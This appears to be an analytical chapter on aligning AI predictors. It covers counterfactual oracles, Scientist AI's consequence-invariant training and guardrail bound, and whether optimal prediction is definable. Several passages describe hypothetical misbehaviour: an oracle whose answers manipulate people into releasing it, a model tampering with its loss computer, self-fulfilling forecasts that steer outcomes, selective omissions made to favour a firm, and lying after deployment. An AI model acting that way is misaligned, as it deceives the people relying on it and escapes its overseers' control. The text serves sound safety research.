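The plain-text method worked by describing a censored AI's answer and then asking for a more objective AI's answer. This is the kind of conditioning that Hubinger and his co-authors recommended, with a different speaker as the target. It shows that the model has the facts, but the model is still predicting what a certain kind of speaker would write, and changing the speaker may not make the model itself any more honest.

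*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related approach. Developers vary the quality of oversight across training cases and tell the model how good it is in each one. After training, they ask the model to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This might draw out more of what the model knows. But training never includes an ideal evaluator, so the model must extrapolate from worse ones, and it could learn to simulate a very well-informed human instead of reporting its own view.

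In all the experiments on recovering knowledge, the researchers could tell that a method worked only because they already had the right answers. On questions they could already answer, a method that recovers the model's knowledge gives the same results as one that recovers what a well-informed person would believe. The experiments are good evidence that models can have knowledge that their outputs don't reveal, but they don't yet show whether anyone can get the truth about the diamond when the camera has fooled every human.

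### What honesty leaves out

The honesty view suits predictors because it doesn't require them to want anything. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that a question about the diamond concerns the outside world, not what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". An honest reporter would also help the researcher who asks a predictor for an alignment paper from 2035. She could ask the reporter who wrote the paper and whether it contains a flaw that would benefit its author. Hubinger and his co-authors couldn't rely on such questions because they assumed no access to the predictor's hidden knowledge.

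This view defines honesty by what the predictor knows rather than by its motives, so there has to be a fact about what it knows. Christiano and colleagues said they had no formal definition of knowledge, but they listed signs of it. For example, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the thing in question and improve the model's predictions. These signs work well for the tampered camera, since the prediction depends on the tampering. They work less well for a model that gives one answer when asked directly and another when asked to check itself, while a probe of its middle layers gives a third. A printed table of next year's weather doesn't seem to know anything, so it can be accurate but neither honest nor dishonest.

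Honest answers can also mislead. Suppose the town council asks an advisory system whether repaired bridges in the region have had problems. The system has data on 400 repaired bridges, 12 of which had to close again within ten years, and on new bridges, which have closed at the same rate. It replies that 12 repaired bridges had to close. This is true and the system believes it, so the answer is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. But if the system left out the other facts to win a construction firm the contract, it was not trying to do what the council wanted.

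Casademunt and colleagues found that censored models sometimes leave out key facts instead of stating false ones. They therefore counted how many known facts each answer mentioned as well as how many it contradicted. They could do this because they had a list of the facts that mattered for each question.

The council could protect itself by asking about new bridges as well. Christiano and colleagues similarly hoped that people would keep asking why things look the way they do until any abnormal cause came to light. This relies on the asker to think of the right questions, or on the system to mention what she would want to know. A weather model that reports a single number doesn't select what to include, so it can't mislead her that way. A system that writes a page of advice has to leave some information out, and it can't choose well without some representation of what she cares about.

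## The view that an aligned predictor has no stake in outcomes

The advisory system left out the figures on new bridges to win a construction firm the contract. A system with no interest in who got the contract might still leave out something important, but it wouldn't choose its omissions to steer the council. Some researchers therefore think an aligned predictor should have no stake in outcomes, so that it doesn't choose its answers for their effects.

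### An answer that nobody reads

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong devised the counterfactual oracle, which Dai examined before he put his question to Hubinger. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) imagined a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle maximises a reward, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement and so earn it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle would always give that answer. They removed the incentive by rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

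Suppose an investor asks an oracle what profit a company will make next year. The oracle puts its answer in a sealed store, and a random device then decides whether anyone will read it. In, say, 99 rounds out of 100, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and the investor reads the answer only after that. The remaining round is an "erasure", in which nobody ever sees the answer. Instead, an automatic system waits for the company's accounts, compares the real profit with the stored answer, and rewards the oracle accordingly.

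Let $F$ be the profit and $o$ the answer, and let $I_E$ be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o),$$

where $S$ is a proper scoring rule, written here so that higher is better. Only erasures pay, so the oracle's best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the profit it expects if nobody reads the forecast. A message that persuades the investor to release it earns nothing, because she reads it after the round has ended. This depends on the automatic scoring system being impossible to manipulate.

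Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the scheme with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, each company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When people did see it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not, because it still forecast 6 for the company that then made 7.8.

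*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out false because someone acted on them, so this may be the right kind of error for warnings. If a town reads that the river will flood the school unless someone acts, it can move the children. If the forecast is erased before anyone reads it, however, the town gets no warning. The paper's own variant avoids this by confining erasures to a "planning world", the model in which the system works out its answer.

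The design also restricts what people can ask. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure, so that there is a result to score. Operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes doubted that operators would keep to this rule, since they would want an answer and could easily rephrase the question. They also imagined two AI companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence on the market but accounts for the other's, so together they can still settle on a self-fulfilling forecast.

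### Erased answers as training examples

Dai restated the design in terms of ordinary machine learning, where an erasure is an episode that the developers selected for training. The model learns from examples whose correct answers come from a source it can't influence. It keeps learning after deployment, so it can adjust as the world changes. The developers pick the training episodes at random, after the model has answered.

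A weather model might forecast correctly in training and then lie to the farmer once it is in use. Under Dai's scheme, it can't tell the two situations apart, because any forecast may later be selected at random as a training example. Christiano, whom Dai quoted, called this a formal guarantee that training and test data don't noticeably differ, provided the model can't predict which episodes will be selected. But the guarantee concerns behaviour over many episodes, so if developers select one episode in a hundred, a single disastrous lie still has a 99% chance of reaching the farmer.

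In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) concluded that the counterfactual approach works for a plain sequence predictor with no utility function as well as for a reward maximiser.

Dai thought it was wrong or misleading to call the counterfactual oracle safe without qualification. An oracle might conclude that it is in a simulation whose controllers will one day change its training signal, or it might foresee a hostile government or AI taking over that signal in the real world. An oracle that predicts a human only approximately might be predicting something human-like with values no human has. Training might also produce a model that minimises something other than its loss on the current episode.

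The researcher Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in the comments on Dai's post. A physical machine computes the loss, so a system looking for ways to lower it might tamper with the machine. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network, doesn't optimise for tampering, and that the worry belongs under inner alignment. Dai accepted this at first and then changed his mind. A model that minimises the true gap between its answer and the correct one could still reduce that gap by changing the correct answer. Developers would need a model that minimises the gap as if it couldn't affect the correct answer, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

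### Scientist AI and its definition of honesty

Rubi and Johannes called an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its predictions. They thought such an oracle would be ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no way to train one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proposed a training method with a similar purpose. LawZero, the organisation Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing the system, called Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues want to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop preferences at all, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a dangerous agent and removed its reason to manipulate people.

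Their predictor $Q$ takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$, and gives a probability that $y$ is true. The statement has to be definite, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The developers start with a prior $P_0$ over causal models of the world and a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ observations. Training pushes $Q(y \mid x)$ towards the posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

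Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic" in approximating this posterior. Its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models, not on any preference about the answers' effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin, the prior is bad, or it lacks the computing power to get close to the posterior.

Friedl and colleagues compare a system's answer with its own probabilities, so the poor weather model that computes 20% and reports 20% is honest by their definition. Bengio and colleagues compare the answer with what the records support. If the records support 70%, the same model is far from the honest answer. This definition lets us say what an honest answer is without first finding out what the network believes. But nobody can compute $P_n$ exactly for a realistic problem, so checking how close an answer is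 to it is hard.

### Separating claims from facts

Most text records what somebody said, so a language model trained to continue it learns to write what people would write, including their sales pitches and lies. The developers of Scientist AI would therefore label each record with its source before training. "Repaired bridges last thirty years" would become "The firm's brochure stated in 2026 that repaired bridges last thirty years", which is true even if the brochure is wrong. Only direct measurements, actual program outputs, and proven statements would enter the dataset as plain facts.

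Whether repaired bridges really last thirty years is then an unobserved variable that helps explain the brochure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim has a prior probability of 0.5. The firm would print it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Reading the brochure should raise the probability of the claim only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6.$$

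If an independent engineer would make the same claim with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it is false, her report alone would raise the claim's probability to 0.9.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, gave the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on this text in the usual way would come to output the same claim. With labelled data, the model would mainly learn from each new page about the people who make the claim.

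A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain a record. When the record is a claim, Bengio and colleagues require these statements to include the claim itself, so that $Q$ learns to give it a probability. An operator can then ask whether repaired bridges last thirty years, rather than what someone would say about them.

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the labelling but do not give a finished algorithm. They assume that with enough data, facts about the world will be central to the best explanations of what people say. They also assume that $Q$ will interpret plain factual statements correctly in subjects where its data consist mostly of claims. They defend both assumptions informally and say developers should test them.

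### Training without feedback from consequences

Consequence-invariant training gives the predictor its "disinterest". It requires that nothing in the loss, the updates or the choice of which trained version to keep rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects and answer questions such as "What would the share price be if you published a forecast of £10?", but no training signal depends on whether anyone likes the result.

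A weather office would normally run two versions of its model for a month and keep whichever made the better forecasts. Bengio and colleagues rule this out because the published forecasts may have affected the events used to compare the versions. The office may add the month's weather to a larger dataset and train a new model on that dataset, but it has to choose between versions by their performance on fixed data.

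Training can select a model for its effects on later episodes even if no one intended it to. In the discussion of Dai's post, the commenter Ofer described a procedure that scrambles the whole network whenever the model fails an episode and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each decision to scramble depends only on the current episode, but any model that survives for a long time must behave in ways that lead to success in later episodes, which could include influencing them. Scientist AI is trained on a fixed dataset, so its answers can't affect later examples in the same run. Bengio and colleagues also add a formal condition, which they illustrate with a random walk.

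A marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. A forecaster publishes the chance that it will move right, and any chance she states from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true chance. If she wanted the marker at +3, she could say 3/4 whenever it was to the left of +3 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. Her forecasts would all be correct, but she would be steering the marker toward +3.

Let $b(z)$ be the forecast minus 1/2 when the marker is at $z$. In this example, the prior treats each future and its mirror image as equally likely, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

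$$b(-z) = -b(z).$$

The forecaster aiming for +3 breaks this rule because she pushes the marker right at both $-1$ and $+1$. But a forecaster can still steer towards zero without breaking it, by pushing right at $-1$ and left at $+1$. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the predictor's questions can express them, but they don't analyse this.

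They place the formal condition on the training process rather than on every predictor it passes through, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors. Let $\sigma$ swap futures that the prior can't tell apart, leaving the past as it was, and let $\sigma Q$ be the mirror image of predictor $Q$ under that swap. If $T(Q \to Q')$ is the chance that the next update turns $Q$ into $Q'$, they require that

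$$T(Q \to Q') = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q').$$

Training must therefore be as likely to move a predictor towards one future as to move its mirror image towards the other. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is hard to verify from a system's behaviour. They also leave open exactly how it relates to the plain ban on rewarding a predictor for consequences.

### The guardrail

Concern about consequences enters the system in a separate layer of code, the scaffold, which decides what to release. (When several forecasts would each make themselves true, this code also chooses among them by explicit, audited rules.) The designers specify a harmful event $H$, and the guardrail asks the predictor how likely $H$ is if the scaffold releases an answer $q$ and if it withholds it. With $c$ for the context, the guardrail computes

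$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the logarithm of the odds. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the scaffold withholds the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the chance of harm is 1% if the scaffold says nothing. An answer that raises the chance to 1.2% has a $\Delta$ of about 0.18, so the scaffold releases it. An answer that raises it to 2% has a $\Delta$ of about 0.70, so the scaffold withholds it.

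This rule treats withholding an answer as the cautious option, which it wouldn't be if the answer were a flood warning. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. The guardrail also relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so dangerous answers could get through if the predictor underestimates the harm they would cause.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering anything. The posterior $P_n$ supplies the probabilities for this comparison, which covers the whole deployment and not just one answer. Their main theorem says that at every training step $t$,

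$$\Pr(Q_t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

They define the two factors by grouping predictors with similar loss into bands. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's starting values are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. The following invented numbers illustrate one training step.

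| Loss band | Dangerous predictors per billion at the start | Dangerous predictors per billion at this step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 4 | 2 times |
| Middle | 5 | 50 | 10 times |
| Low | 1 | 20 | 20 times |

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 5 per billion. If no other step has a larger increase, we can take $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be 20. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most 100 per billion, or one in ten million. If 10% of training runs are in the high band at this step, 30% in the middle band and 60% in the low band, the actual chance is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 20 = 27.4$ per billion. The bound is higher because it combines the worst starting fraction from one band with the worst increase from another.

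The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction starts at no more than $R_{\text{shell}}$ and stays within $C_{\text{bad}}$ times its starting value during training, so the average over the bands is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The theorem requires $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be finite but doesn't show that it is small. If it were 200 million in the example, the bound would be 1 and would give no protection.

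### The assumptions behind the bound

The safety case therefore depends on the size of the two factors, and Bengio and colleagues argue informally that both should be small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, they consider a guardrail that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues describe this figure as illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

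But the figure is so small largely because it treats the errors as independent. If one wind gauge in a hundred jams at zero, the chance that a given gauge produces ten thousand matching errors is about 1%, because a single fault causes all of them. An internal aim could also cause many errors at once, as could a simple misunderstanding of what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that a coordinated pattern of errors is rare within its loss band, whatever produces it. In an appendix, however, they acknowledge that such a pattern could stop being rare if the network can vary in the harmful directions with little effect on its loss.

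The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing to dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if danger happened to correlate with something that affects the updates, such as gradient size. The argument seems reasonable against deliberate selection for harm. It is weaker against the worry that some aims improve a network's predictions, since training would then favour those aims. Evidence that prediction training produces such aims would count against a small $C_{\text{bad}}$.

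Nobody can directly compute either factor. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starts and having red teams (people who try to make a system fail) search for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. The low-loss bands would be especially hard to sample, because a network with random starting values almost never predicts well.

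Even if the product of the two factors were small, the deployed system would not be safe without a further assumption about the posterior. A predictor that matched $P_n$ exactly would still have to stay within the limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ over a whole deployment. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, but small increases in risk from many acceptable answers can add up. If a hundred answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases accumulated, a 1% chance of harm would become a chance of more than 99%. Developers would have to check that the predictor stays within the limit for each deployment, or cap the total risk another way.

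For readers who doubt the argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. If $Q$ approaches $P_n$ as computing power grows, and the guardrail is adequate for $P_n$, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. They assume that $Q$ converges to $P_n$ on the questions people ask. Like Shah's argument from infinite data, this result does not establish whether the system is safe before it reaches the limit.

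The paper reports no experiments. The tests it proposes include checking whether a predictor treats "X" differently from "someone claimed X", and whether its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation. Bengio and colleagues don't intend to build the predictor from an existing language model, but they suggest that retraining one on labelled data could show whether the method has advantages. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on the system was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. They described an open problem, which is how to ensure that the predictor accurately evaluates what would happen if it gave a different answer.

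### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only harm from the predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse of an honest predictor and uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The argument also doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors, as in the case of the two companies forecasting semiconductor prices. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, in which independent verification and operational controls supplement the predictor's assessments.

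A posterior that misses the hazard is also out of scope. Suppose a new drug damages the liver after ten years, but the dataset contains no evidence of this. $P_n$ gives the damage a very low probability, so the guardrail allows a recommendation of the drug. The predictor doesn't count as dangerous, because the definition uses the same posterior to judge the danger.

This view matters for Christiano's argument about hostile agents in the universal prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, which might also give some weight to such agents. They reply that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without itself being a malicious agent. If that model came to dominate the posterior, they expect that people could find it by questioning the system, and that the posterior would predict the agent's harms and make the guardrail more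 cautious. This reply seems right when the predictor is modelling a criminal. It seems less convincing for agents who control the output of a simulated world, since they could make it predict that no harm will occur. The false prediction would then be part of $P_n$ itself, so the theorem wouldn't count it as a danger.

Their reply on latent knowledge relies on the Explainer. To answer a hard question, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements in plain language. $Q$ gives each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. If the system were running the SmartVault, one statement might be "someone has tampered with the camera". An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion should make the probabilities inconsistent, and the loss penalises inconsistency.

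Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem, because a network may contain knowledge that it can't put into such statements. They argue that their bound doesn't require a full solution, since hidden knowledge is dangerous only if it produces coordinated errors about harm, which the bound already covers. But the difficulty is then in showing that such errors are rare.

The network might also learn the wrong meaning for the plain statements. It might use "The diamond is on the pedestal" as a label for what a well-informed person would believe, as with the human simulator. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the true meaning because one fact about the world can compactly explain many measurements and claims from different sources. That is plausible where the evidence includes measurements that don't depend on human judgment, but less so where every source would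 be wrong in the same way. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result, which they extended to Scientist AI, concerns this risk.

### Disinterest as a definition of alignment

Even if the bound fails, disinterest might still be a good account of what an aligned predictor is. Unlike Hubinger's approach to HCH, it doesn't require a person like Hugh as the target, so it applies equally well to rainfall, share prices and internet text. In a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Bengio, Robert Wiblin compares the predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The small weather model, which was awkward for Christiano's definition, is now the standard example of an aligned predictor.

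The claim that a predictor is disinterested could be about the system itself or about how it was trained. In the introduction on LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues write that the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they write that it "is given no stake". The second wording is easier to defend because developers can inspect a training procedure. But Christiano's warning against inferring a system's motives from what training selected for applies here too, since training that rewards no aims might still produce a system that has some.

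A disinterested predictor also isn't necessarily useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that gives every statement a probability of 50% is perfectly consequence-invariant. To make the predictor informative, they separately require it to approximate the posterior. Even then, it would answer the council and the construction firm with the same accuracy, without trying to help either.

What people want enters the design through the harmful event $H$ that the guardrail uses, which Bengio and colleagues leave humans to choose. They remark that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher definition is enough here, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it, and the predictor is never trained to cause or prevent $H$.

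## Whether perfect prediction can be defined for a general predictor

Bengio and his co-authors can say what their predictor should answer because they choose a prior and a dataset, which together determine a posterior. Hubinger's test instead refers to an optimal predictor. In *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, Finnveden pointed out that "optimal" is undefined without a loss function and a distribution of data on which to measure it. He found a rigorous definition "surprisingly annoying" to construct, mainly because of the data.

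Let $D(x)$ be how often question $x$ comes up, $D(y \mid x)$ the chance that its correct answer is $y$, and $\ell$ a proper scoring rule. The loss of a model $M$ is

$$L(M) = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y D(y \mid x)\,\ell(M(x), y).$$

If the class of models includes every function, as Hubinger allowed, a model is optimal when it gives the probabilities $D(y \mid x)$ for every question with $D(x) > 0$, and it can give any answer when $D(x) = 0$. If the weather office scores its model only on days from June to August, a model that gives arbitrary forecasts for January can still be optimal. Hubinger's test covers every optimal model, including this one, so the distribution has to include every question that matters. It also has to supply a correct answer to each of them, which is harder.

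### Four ways to fix the right answer

Finnveden distinguished four cases by what determines the correct answer.

| What fixes the answer | Example | What an optimal model does |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Playing chess | Gets the best result that the rules allow it to get |
| Events | Predicting what a camera will record | Predicts what the camera goes on to record |
| A human labeller | Labelling photographs, or imitating Hugh | Answers as the labeller would have answered |
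| Nothing | Continuing a new prompt after training on internet text | Undefined until someone extends the data |

Finnveden called the chess case unambiguous because a program can check who won. Even in chess, though, the best move can depend on the opponent. For predictions of events, someone still has to decide how much information the model should have. An optimal weather model could be one that assigns rain a probability of 1 before every wet day and 0 before every dry one, or one that gives the best probabilities given its uncertainty. Finnveden didn't think this choice mattered very much.

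Human labels are less straightforward. People usually stop labelling when training ends, so when a user submits a new photograph, there is no recorded label to compare with the model's answer. Finnveden proposed using the label that the labeller would have given. If the labeller would call a blurry animal a husky seven times in ten and a wolf three times in ten, the optimal model gives those labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, whatever the animal really is. This definition relies on an event that never happened, but the event is fairly easy to imagine because only the photograph has to change.

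Finnveden's examples of unlabelled training were GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the image generator DALL-E. Both learned from a large body of existing material, and people then used them for quite different purposes. When a user types a new prompt into such a model, nobody will ever observe the correct continuation.

### What a prompt reveals about its writer

We can't define perfect prediction by treating the internet as one big labeller and asking how it would respond to the prompt. Finnveden shows why with the prompt "Hi I'm Lukas and…". The model has to infer who would write those words, so we can't hold the world fixed as we did with the photograph.

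Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a continuation and $w$ the writer. The probability $p(y \mid x)$ follows the conditioning formula of Hubinger and colleagues, so it gives each possible writer the weight $p(w \mid x)$. If we instead picked a writer at random and somehow made her type the prompt, the probability would be

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_w p(w)\,p(y \mid x, w).$$

The notation $do(x)$ comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that someone sets $x$ from outside, so its value carries no information about its usual causes. Suppose 2% of people who introduce themselves online are German, but 60% of those who begin "Hi, I'm Lukas" are. Suppose also that half the Germans go on to mention Germany and nobody else does. The chance that the text mentions Germany is then 30% if we condition on the prompt "Hi, I'm Lukas" and 1% if we impose that prompt on a random writer.

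Imposing the prompt also leads to a very odd question, which Finnveden described as guessing what a random person would say on learning that they had just typed "Hi I'm Lukas and…". A woman called Maria might well write, "Sorry, I have no idea why I wrote that." For the photograph, $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y \mid do(x))$ agree, provided that the developers ignore who the labeller is when choosing which picture to show her.

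In general, a record of what happened doesn't determine the answer to a question about $do(x)$. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from records of her choices. The model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. If it treats its choice as if it were the expert's, it assigns probability one to having found the prize, although the real chance is one half. But if opening a box caused the prize to be there, probability one would be correct, and the records would look the same. The paper concludes that one has to know the causal structure to work out the effect of an intervention.

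### Why training data do not settle the continuation

Even with $p(y \mid x)$ as the target, the training text doesn't determine that distribution for a new prompt. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the general problem with someone who guesses each morning whether her oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Whatever rule she uses to guess from earlier bowls, she makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. If all eight are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, including the rule that tomorrow will be the opposite of today.

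Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating every history as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so they don't conclude that all rules are equally good. But any rule for getting from data to predictions still needs some assumption that the data don't supply.

Unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't remove this need. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, considered a tiny language whose texts are all a run of a's followed by an equal number of b's, such as "aabb". No text in this language begins with "abaa", so the correct continuation of that prompt is undefined. One model might add "bb" to make the numbers equal and another might add more a's, but both could have a perfect loss.

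Reizinger and colleagues trained a small language model on these texts and gave it prompts that broke the rule about order. It still made the numbers equal 43.7% of the time. They then trained two more models with extra data, designed to encourage this behaviour in one and discourage it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they made the numbers equal. The loss therefore couldn't explain the 43.7%, which the researchers attributed to the inductive bias of training.

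Even if every English text has some probability, which would make the optimum unique, a rare prompt has almost no effect on the loss. Suppose a prompt makes up one in a trillion cases, and a model gives its only correct continuation a probability of one in a million. This adds about $10^{-12} \times \ln(10^6)$, or 0.000000000014, to the average logarithmic loss. Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. In the setting they studied, a model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution and lack this ability, even though the true distribution has it.

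Models trained in the same way can also differ a lot on unfamiliar questions. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 training runs of one language model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models performed similarly on an ordinary test set, but their accuracy on one category of unusual examples ranged from 4% to 76%. The researchers could tell which models had generalised well because they knew the correct answers, but when a text predictor is given a new prompt, it may be unclear what generalising well would mean.

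Hubinger and colleagues compared a language model's training data to the output of a camera, meaning the whole procedure that collects and filters text from the internet. Suppose, for example, that a user asks for an article dated 2050. If the camera stops where the training data end, the article must have been written earlier and given a false date, so it is probably fiction. If the camera keeps running, the article could really be from 2050. The training data fit both descriptions of the camera equally well, because they contain no text from 2050.

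Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that the models of the time mostly wrote from the standpoint of the present. One version of GPT-3.5 often labeled newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had labeled the same excerpts authentic with earlier dates. But the pattern was irregular, and the model might label an article inauthentic when it was dated 2050 and authentic again when it was dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could encourage real forecasts by training models on text in chronological order, but they were undecided about whether that would be better. Developers who do this seem to be choosing what counts as a correct prediction as well as training the model to make it.

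The discussion *What exactly is GPT-3's base objective?* was an attempt to settle what GPT-3 was trained to do. "Predict the next word" could apply to any text, to typical internet text from 2019, to the dataset OpenAI used, or only to the parts of that dataset that GPT-3 saw. The readings tied to the dataset match the training most closely, but they provide no standard for prompts outside it. They would therefore make inner alignment failure impossible by definition, since a model can't fall short of an objective that doesn't apply. One commenter accepted that there is "no fact of the matter" about the training signal for text that GPT-3 never trained on, and didn't consider this a problem. But it is a problem for Hubinger's test, because people mostly use such models on new prompts.

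### Three ways to extend the data

To define an optimal GPT-3, Finnveden needed a hypothetical process that would produce far more internet text than exists. He considered three.

One could update a universal prior on the training data and treat the result as the true distribution. Finnveden rejected this because of the malign-prior argument. Which universal prior to use is also unclear. He mentioned one based on a simple programming language such as Python, and the "true" prior from which our universe was sampled, if that idea is coherent. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that choosing the underlying machine arbitrarily is standard. But if changing the machine shortens one explanation by ten bits relative to another, its relative weight rises by a factor of about 1,000, which could easily change the most probable continuation of a single prompt.

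The correct continuation could instead be the one that humans would give if they became very good at predicting the training text. This would probably give sensible answers to "Hi, I'm Lukas and…". However, Finnveden wanted a definition that still works for systems far better than humans. Under this one, a model's answer would count as wrong if it relied on a real pattern that no human could notice. He thought Christiano's proposal "Learning the prior" might combine human intuitions about generalisation with superhuman ability. But we could be confident in it only after solving many alignment problems, so we can't yet use it to define an aligned predictor.

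Finnveden preferred a definition based on quantum randomness. It starts from some point in the past, such as the creation of the internet, and considers every way history could have gone from there because of quantum events. Quantum theory gives each of these histories a weight. We discard every history that doesn't contain, in 2020, a model with GPT-3's design and exactly its training data. In most of the rest, the researchers also have some text they didn't use for training. The correct distribution is the weighted mixture of all this unused text.

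This has the advantage of not depending on anyone's prior or on human ability. GPT-3's training data contain so many details about our world that any history with the same data would closely resemble ours, but small differences between those histories should still provide a wide range of text. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, said that when we condition a model, we sample from its own beliefs about the world, not from real quantum branches. Their account describes what a predictor does with a prompt, but it can't serve as an independent standard, because a model could follow its own beliefs perfectly even if those beliefs were bad.

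Finnveden was wary of how contrived his definition was. It has to specify the year 2020, or it would include histories in which our distant descendants simulate us and train GPT-3 again. It also has to specify how to count a history in which someone trained the model twice, or in which there is more unused text than usual, though he didn't expect these details to matter. A commenter objected that specifying the quantum prior would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have. Finnveden suggested instead using our uncertainty about the exact positions of particles in a world whose large-scale state we know, but he admitted this was much vaguer.

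He was also unsure about using the quantum definition for labelled data, because some questions almost never occur in any ordinary history. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that its publishers challenged people to factorise, and nobody was known to have done it by 2020. A question that includes the correct factors would appear only in very strange histories, perhaps ones where a government had secretly made a breakthrough. The "correct" answer would then be whatever people write in those histories. Hubinger and colleagues had a similar worry about asking for a present-day solution to the alignment problem. Such a solution is so unlikely to exist that the predictor might infer a bizarre explanation, such as a malign superintelligence having tricked everyone. People would often want a powerful predictor most for questions like these.

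### The questions a model actually meets

Hubinger's definition in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* avoids imaginary data by covering only the data points that the model actually encounters. The researcher Richard Ngo assumed Hubinger meant every data point the model *could* encounter, since otherwise a model could satisfy the definition by memorising a finite list of answers.

Hubinger said he did mean the weaker condition. A requirement about everything the model could encounter would be stronger than he needed and harder to define, because it relies on a counterfactual. Another commenter thought this didn't answer Ngo. A model that has memorised all the answers has a perfect loss, so it is always among the optimal models. If such a model isn't intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned under Hubinger's definition.

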